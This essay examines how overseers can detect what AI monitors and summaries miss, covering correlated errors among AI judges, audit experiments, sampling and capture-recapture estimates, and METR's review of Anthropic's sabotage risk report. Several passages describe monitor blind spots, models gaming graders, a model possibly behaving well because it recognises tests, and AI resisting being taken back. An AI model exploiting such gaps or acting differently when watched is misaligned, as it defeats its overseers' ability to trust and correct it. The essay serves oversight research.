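Overseers already depend on AI when there is too much for people to read, as Anthropic did when it searched millions of transcripts after its 2026 incidents. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) examines AI's role in decisions about whether to use force. Plenty of evidence also shows that effort shifts towards what overseers measure, from English hospitals given targets to AI models that work to satisfy their grader.

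A minister who reads an AI briefing can still visit a hospital. Other sources of information decay only if people stop using them, paying for them or learning the necessary skills. Kulveit and colleagues plausibly predict that people and companies will invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace.

Autocrats may be especially vulnerable to misleading overviews because they have suppressed many of their other sources of information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning appeals to such rulers because it seems to offer a way to learn what citizens think without elections or a free press. But the ruler's ideology influences which data officials collect and what they ask a model to look for, so the results will tend to confirm what the ruler already believes.

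If two districts have equal numbers of dissidents but the police have always sent 60 percent of their patrols to the first, that district will produce about 60 percent of the arrests. A model that then assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will keep the split at 60 to 40, and every year's figures will seem to confirm that the first district is more disloyal. Democracies can make the same mistake, but Farrell and colleagues argue that people there have a better chance of exposing it through protest.

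One of their examples gives evidence on both sides. Xi Jinping, China's leader, long presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI. He later acknowledged that officials had moved people from their rural homes into city flats to improve the statistics. The technology had not prevented this, but he did learn of it.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and describes a test of them by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity. Because people censor themselves on Weibo, their posts were poor training data for a model meant to recognise dangerous opinions. Adding many more Weibo posts barely improved the model's accuracy, but adding posts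 that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the censors' control, improved it significantly.

That is good evidence that an independent source can supply information that a larger amount of distorted data can't. But it concerns censorship and doesn't show that AI leads autocrats to make worse decisions. Autocrats can lose touch with reality without AI. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who therefore values loyalty over competence and becomes more likely to make bad decisions. Rulers can also notice the effects of AI errors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that a system for detecting threats needs a threshold, and that a high one misses real threats while a low one leads the state to punish harmless people, which can cause a backlash that a ruler will find hard to overlook.

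In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, an open website where people predict events. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts had moved towards those of AI models, but also towards the correct answers. After allowing for the gain in accuracy, Spiro found no significant AI influence.

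The result is only weak evidence against decay. The test had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its second measurement came only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy AI, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than AI's.

### When reviewers share blind spots

If five reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, a fault will get past all five 0.001 percent of the time (0.1⁵). If they share every blind spot, it will get past all five 10 percent of the time, so together they catch no more than one reviewer would.

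Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose 2 percent of faults are invisible to all five reviewers. Each reviewer also misses about 8.2 percent of the rest, independently, which keeps the individual miss rate at 10 percent. The probability that all five miss a fault is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 2%

This is 2,000 times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring it below 2 percent. Yet the correlation between any two reviewers' misses would be only about 0.18, so a manager who compared them in pairs might think they were fairly independent.

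*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that comparing reviewers in pairs can't reveal how often a whole group fails. An invented test with four faults shows why. In both teams below, each reviewer misses two faults, and each pair of reviewers has exactly one missed fault in common.

| | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
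| Second team | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | None |

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent, compared with the roughly 2 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, they all failed on the same 12.7 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared error. Still, no method that chooses among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

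Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on the first set (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent on the second (13 percent by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

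Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues convert *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

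equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For the three models and three of Google's Gemini models together, ρ was 0.44, so the six were worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3. Small models have the same problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

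A second monitor from another company may therefore make the same errors as the first. Kim and colleagues found that errors were somewhat more similar within companies than between them. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as models from one provider. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that using an AI auditor from a different model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the model it checked.

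Adding weaker models can help, because their errors differ more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote went from 90 to 91.5 percent accurate. But a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3 percent accurate, so the larger group's greater independence did not make it the most accurate.

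A majority vote can also hide the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. An overseer who saw only the vote would not know that one model had disagreed and been right.

Models' forecasts may be more alike than their reasoning. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

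An AI reviewer can also overrate a system that shares its errors. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Across nine AI judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

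Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether shared errors spread across institutions. They simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error. Still, the simulation shows that separate institutions can shut out the same people without any agreement between them. The idea that ministries, banks and newspapers would all overlook the same serious danger is still conjecture.

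### Would anyone notice in time?

People can learn that a dashboard is wrong from physical events, market prices, journalists or rivals. A famine empties shops even if the reported harvest was good, and an investor can profit by discovering that a company's sales are false. If each of these four sources independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing a serious failure within a year, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent. If all four depended on the same AI summaries, it could be as low as 50 percent. These independent checks are a strong reason today to doubt that a misleading overview would contribute to a catastrophe, but that reason would weaken if people lost independent knowledge and institutions came to make the same errors.

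History gives some reassurance, since people corrected most known monitoring failures. But the list is biased, because nobody can include failures that nobody discovered. An eventual correction may also come too late. To prevent irreversible harm, overseers need:

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

If a lake can absorb pollution for thirty years before its fish die out, a government that takes two years to notice and one year to act has plenty of time. The same three-year delay would be far too long in a famine.

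In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why handing work to AI might become irreversible. Society would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to take it back. Ordinary technology already creates some dependence of the first kind, but people can usually rebuild an alternative given enough time. The second reason assumes AI systems that are able and inclined to resist on a scale nobody has observed.

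The speed of change affects both reasons. Christiano centred his 2021 story on a period of about three years, and guessed that the real one might last anywhere from three to thirty. He thought slower change would make the story much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

Early failures might also prompt people to act. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that by fixing small failures quickly, society could avoid the medium-sized ones that would persuade it to pay for expensive precautions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both extended their monitoring after serious incidents, which is some evidence against this. But somebody eventually detected those failures, and the companies could still change their own procedures.

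Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition and political conflict. People also respond to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a healthy bank because they think it will fail. Opposition to AI could therefore begin long before any indicator showed harm.

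This criticism is fair in that these accounts give little attention to politics, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that companies or states that held back would lose out to competitors, and that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't predict a safe outcome, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict. Opposition would help only if it addressed the real danger, and people who relied on the same faulty summaries as their government might campaign against the wrong one.

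## Which checks reveal what a dashboard hides?

People who suspect that a summary is wrong need to check it against information that never passed through it, such as a sample dug from a finished road, a second reading from the same chimney, or a transcript that the monitor didn't flag. Every such check misses some faults, and most checks work only if the checker has something to gain from telling the truth.

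### Audits of village roads

In the early 2000s an Indonesian programme gave villages about $8,800 each for small building projects, most often to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A team of villagers bought the materials, hired workers and reported the costs. Team members could steal by inflating the quantities, prices or wages in their reports. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java that tested whether audits would reduce such theft.

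Government auditors normally visited about 4 percent of projects. Olken randomly chose groups of neighbouring villages, 283 villages in all. These villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors later read out their findings at an open village meeting.

To measure theft without trusting the accounts, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The researchers also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals. The gap between reported and estimated costs was 27.7 percent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in villages that expected one. An audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468.

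Why did so much still go missing when an audit was certain? The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but it was mostly irregular paperwork, such as missing receipts, which could not prove a crime. Stealing an amount *G* is a bad bet for an official only if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability of an audit, *d* is the probability that an audit produces proof, and *L* is what the official loses if it does. The experiment raised *p* from 0.04 to 1 but left *d* low. If one audit in twenty produces proof, an official will be deterred from stealing $500 only by a potential loss of more than $10,000. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimated that audits cut the missing money in their villages to about 6 percent.

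Bad paperwork was still a useful clue to missing money. Villages whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the road did not predict how much was missing.

The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and the auditors did not check who had been hired. Olken thinks these jobs were probably a substitute for theft, though relatives may have been hired because they were more reliable workers.

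Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. When the village government distributed them, local leaders could give them to their supporters.

The experiment tested audits that everybody knew were coming, so it is weaker evidence for surprise inspections. But surprise would have prevented English hospitals from bringing in extra staff just for the week when officials measured waiting times. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost. The main long-term danger is bribery. The experiment lasted for only one round of projects, and villages that meet the same auditors every year may learn how to pay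 them off, so Olken suggests rotating the auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the state's regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants over two years.

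| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the repeats |

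Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The experiment reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly for those in the experimental group, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off power for plants slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

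Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reports became more accurate just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Over a longer period, the engineering colleges might start to collude with the auditors. Plants could also win auditors over by buying other services from them, as Chinese cities did with the firms that ran their air monitors.

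The US government still vets the security of cloud services with something close to Gujarat's old system. Its programme, FedRAMP, relies partly on outside assessors that the cloud companies hire and pay. In 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on FedRAMP's long review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. According to a former reviewer, two of Microsoft's assessors told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could barely get the information they needed to assess the service properly. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might not criticise a client in an official report.

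Kratos, one of the assessors, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it cooperated throughout, and the agency that houses FedRAMP sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. But if the former reviewer is right, anyone who read only the official assessment missed the most important thing the assessors knew.

FedRAMP's team concluded in 2024 that it could not confidently assess the service's security. FedRAMP still authorised the service that December, largely because agencies had been using it during the review and could not easily stop. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, presents the episode as a warning to agencies now adopting AI.

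### How many cases did everybody miss?

An honest inspector who finds nothing may just have been unlucky. If a share *p* of all sessions contain a fault, the probability that a random sample of *n* sessions contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a company reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In ten million sessions, that rate would mean 10,000 faulty ones. This limit holds only if the readers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 20,000.

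Reading a random sample of the sessions a monitor did not flag is the most direct way to find out what it misses. A company that reads only flagged sessions can't estimate how many cases it is missing. Suppose a monitor has found 5,000 real cases in ten million sessions, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions contains three more. At that rate, the monitor has missed about 10,000 cases and found only about a third of the total. This estimate is rough because it is based on three cases, and the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2,000 to 29,000.

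Two independent searches can help when faults are too rare for sampling. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 cases of misbehaviour and a separate search finds 20, of which 15 are also among the monitor's 60. The monitor has caught 15 of the search's 20 cases, or 75 percent. If it catches 75 percent of all cases, then its 60 are three quarters of the total:

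60 × 20 / 15 = 80

The two searches have found 60 + 20 − 15 = 65 different cases, so about 15 remain unseen. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared cases. With 12 shared cases instead of 15, the estimated total would be 100 instead of 80.

It also depends on the searches being independent, and they usually aren't, because the same conspicuous cases tend to appear in both. The table shows 150 invented cases that would, on average, produce the same figures.

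| | Actual number | Found by the monitor | Found by the search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 50 | 48 | 15 | 14.4 |
| Subtle cases | 100 | 12 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 20 | 15 |

The formula still gives 80, but 85 cases remain unseen instead of 15. The search mostly found obvious cases, which the monitor is good at catching, so the monitor looked better than it is. Estimating obvious and less obvious cases separately would give the right answer in theory, but an expected overlap of 0.6 cases is too small for a usable estimate.

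For this reason I'd treat a capture-recapture figure as a minimum unless there is good reason to think the searches find different things. If each search tends to find cases that the other misses, the formula gives too high a total. Two AI monitors make a poor pair because models share many errors. Pairing a monitor with staff reports may not be much better. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees reported, which by this formula would mean that it missed nothing.

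### Checks on AI-written summaries

An overseer who relies on AI summaries can combine several fairly cheap checks.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw records | Little by itself, but the other checks need them | Storage and privacy | Nobody opens them |
| Link each claim to its source | Invented or exaggerated claims | Time to follow the links | It can't reveal what the summary left out |
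| Read a random sample of unflagged records | Cases the monitor missed | Many hours for each rare case | Readers don't recognise the fault |
| Insert known test cases | A monitor that has stalled or misses certain faults | Writing realistic cases | Real cases look different |
| Publish coverage | Systems that nobody monitors | Keeping a full inventory | The inventory is incomplete |
| Compare different summarisers | Points that one of them dropped or changed | A second model, and somebody to settle disagreements | Both left out the same thing |

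Comparing summarisers, as Lee and colleagues did with company filings, is useful mainly because it shows people where to look in the original.

Test cases give a second way to estimate what a monitor misses. If staff slip 50 transcripts of known misbehaviour into the monitor's queue and it flags 40, it catches about 80 percent of cases like those. If it has found 60 real cases, the total would be about 75 (60/0.8), so it would have missed about 15. Even a monitor that catches all of 30 test cases might still miss one case in ten, by the rule of three.

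Test cases also check everything that happens after the monitor raises an alarm. If the operators in Ohio had been sent a test alarm every ten minutes, they would have known long before the first major line failed that their software had stalled. But people write tests for faults they have already thought of, so a monitor could score 100 percent on invented break-ins and still accept an agent's sincere but mistaken belief that everything is a simulation.

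In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which safeguards a reader could clearly identify.

| Safeguard | Documents that clearly showed it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| A pause or review before actions with serious consequences | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
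| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo counted a check as independent only if the document explained something specific about the checker, such as what evidence it used or whether it could stop the agent. Asking the same model again did not automatically count. Another 36 documents mentioned validation without making clear whether it was independent. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a detailed log can become a substitute for accountability if users are left to find the errors when it is too late to intervene.

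The counts don't show how common these safeguards are in practice. One person did most of the coding, the sample favoured detailed technical documents, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public. Research papers on what agents can do also wouldn't normally explain how a customer could appeal. The gap between 37 and 4 is still large enough to suggest that developers have put more work into recording actions than into explaining who checks them.

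The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of reports with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes legibility among its ten principles for managing AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it separately from auditability and human oversight, which makes sense because an auditor can accept a log that the person in charge cannot read. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand or verify the oversight, and they call for more research on how to verify it.

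### Outside review of an AI company

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The company judged this risk very low but not negligible. METR received the unredacted text and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion but calls several supporting claims weak.

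One of the problems was a misleading summary. Anthropic's report said that 0 of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. But another Anthropic document showed that three of them had first called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have had good reasons or felt pressure, but a reader who saw only the zero would not know that any answers had changed. METR counted this as a minor issue.

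METR's larger concern was that the model might behave well because it could tell when it was being tested. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there could be more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Several of its recommendations match the checks above. It advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100 percent of its staff's sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, instead of 10 percent, and to test the monitoring by trying to defeat it. For important reviews, it recommended using several different models and having people verify the results. It also suggested setting aside some tests that nobody may use to improve the model, so that good scores on them would still be informative.

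Another Anthropic risk report from the same month had a simpler error. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Outside review can also improve a report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues. The final version listed three, and Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier problems by then.

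The arrangement has some of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old system, since the company decides whom to invite and what to show them. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. METR says it only had to reword one minor point, and that it wants future agreements to cover redactions but not a veto. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company did veto one, outsiders might never learn it existed. Not every report gets an outside review, either. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that can request one for the company's August 2026 report had not done so.

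### Privacy and cost

Reading 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which a large company can easily staff. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.001 percent would take 25,000 hours, or more than a dozen people working full-time for a year. Sampling heavily where a fault would do the most harm usually makes more sense. If 100,000 of the ten million sessions involve agents with access to sensitive systems, finding no faults in a sample of 3,000 from that group limits the group's faulty sessions to about 100. The company would know no more about the other 9.9 million, but it might reasonably accept that.

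Privacy is harder to deal with, because every extra transcript a person reads may contain somebody's medical worries, trade secrets or passwords. An employer can also watch its staff through logs meant for checking agents. Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting who may see the records, for what purpose and for how long, and giving different readers different views of the same record. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking, the traveller needs to know what the agent did, who authorised it and how to get it corrected, but doesn't need to see the rest of the session.

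Automatic deletion protects people even if a company later breaks its own rules on access, but it also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the January 2026 break-in would have been gone before anyone found it in August.
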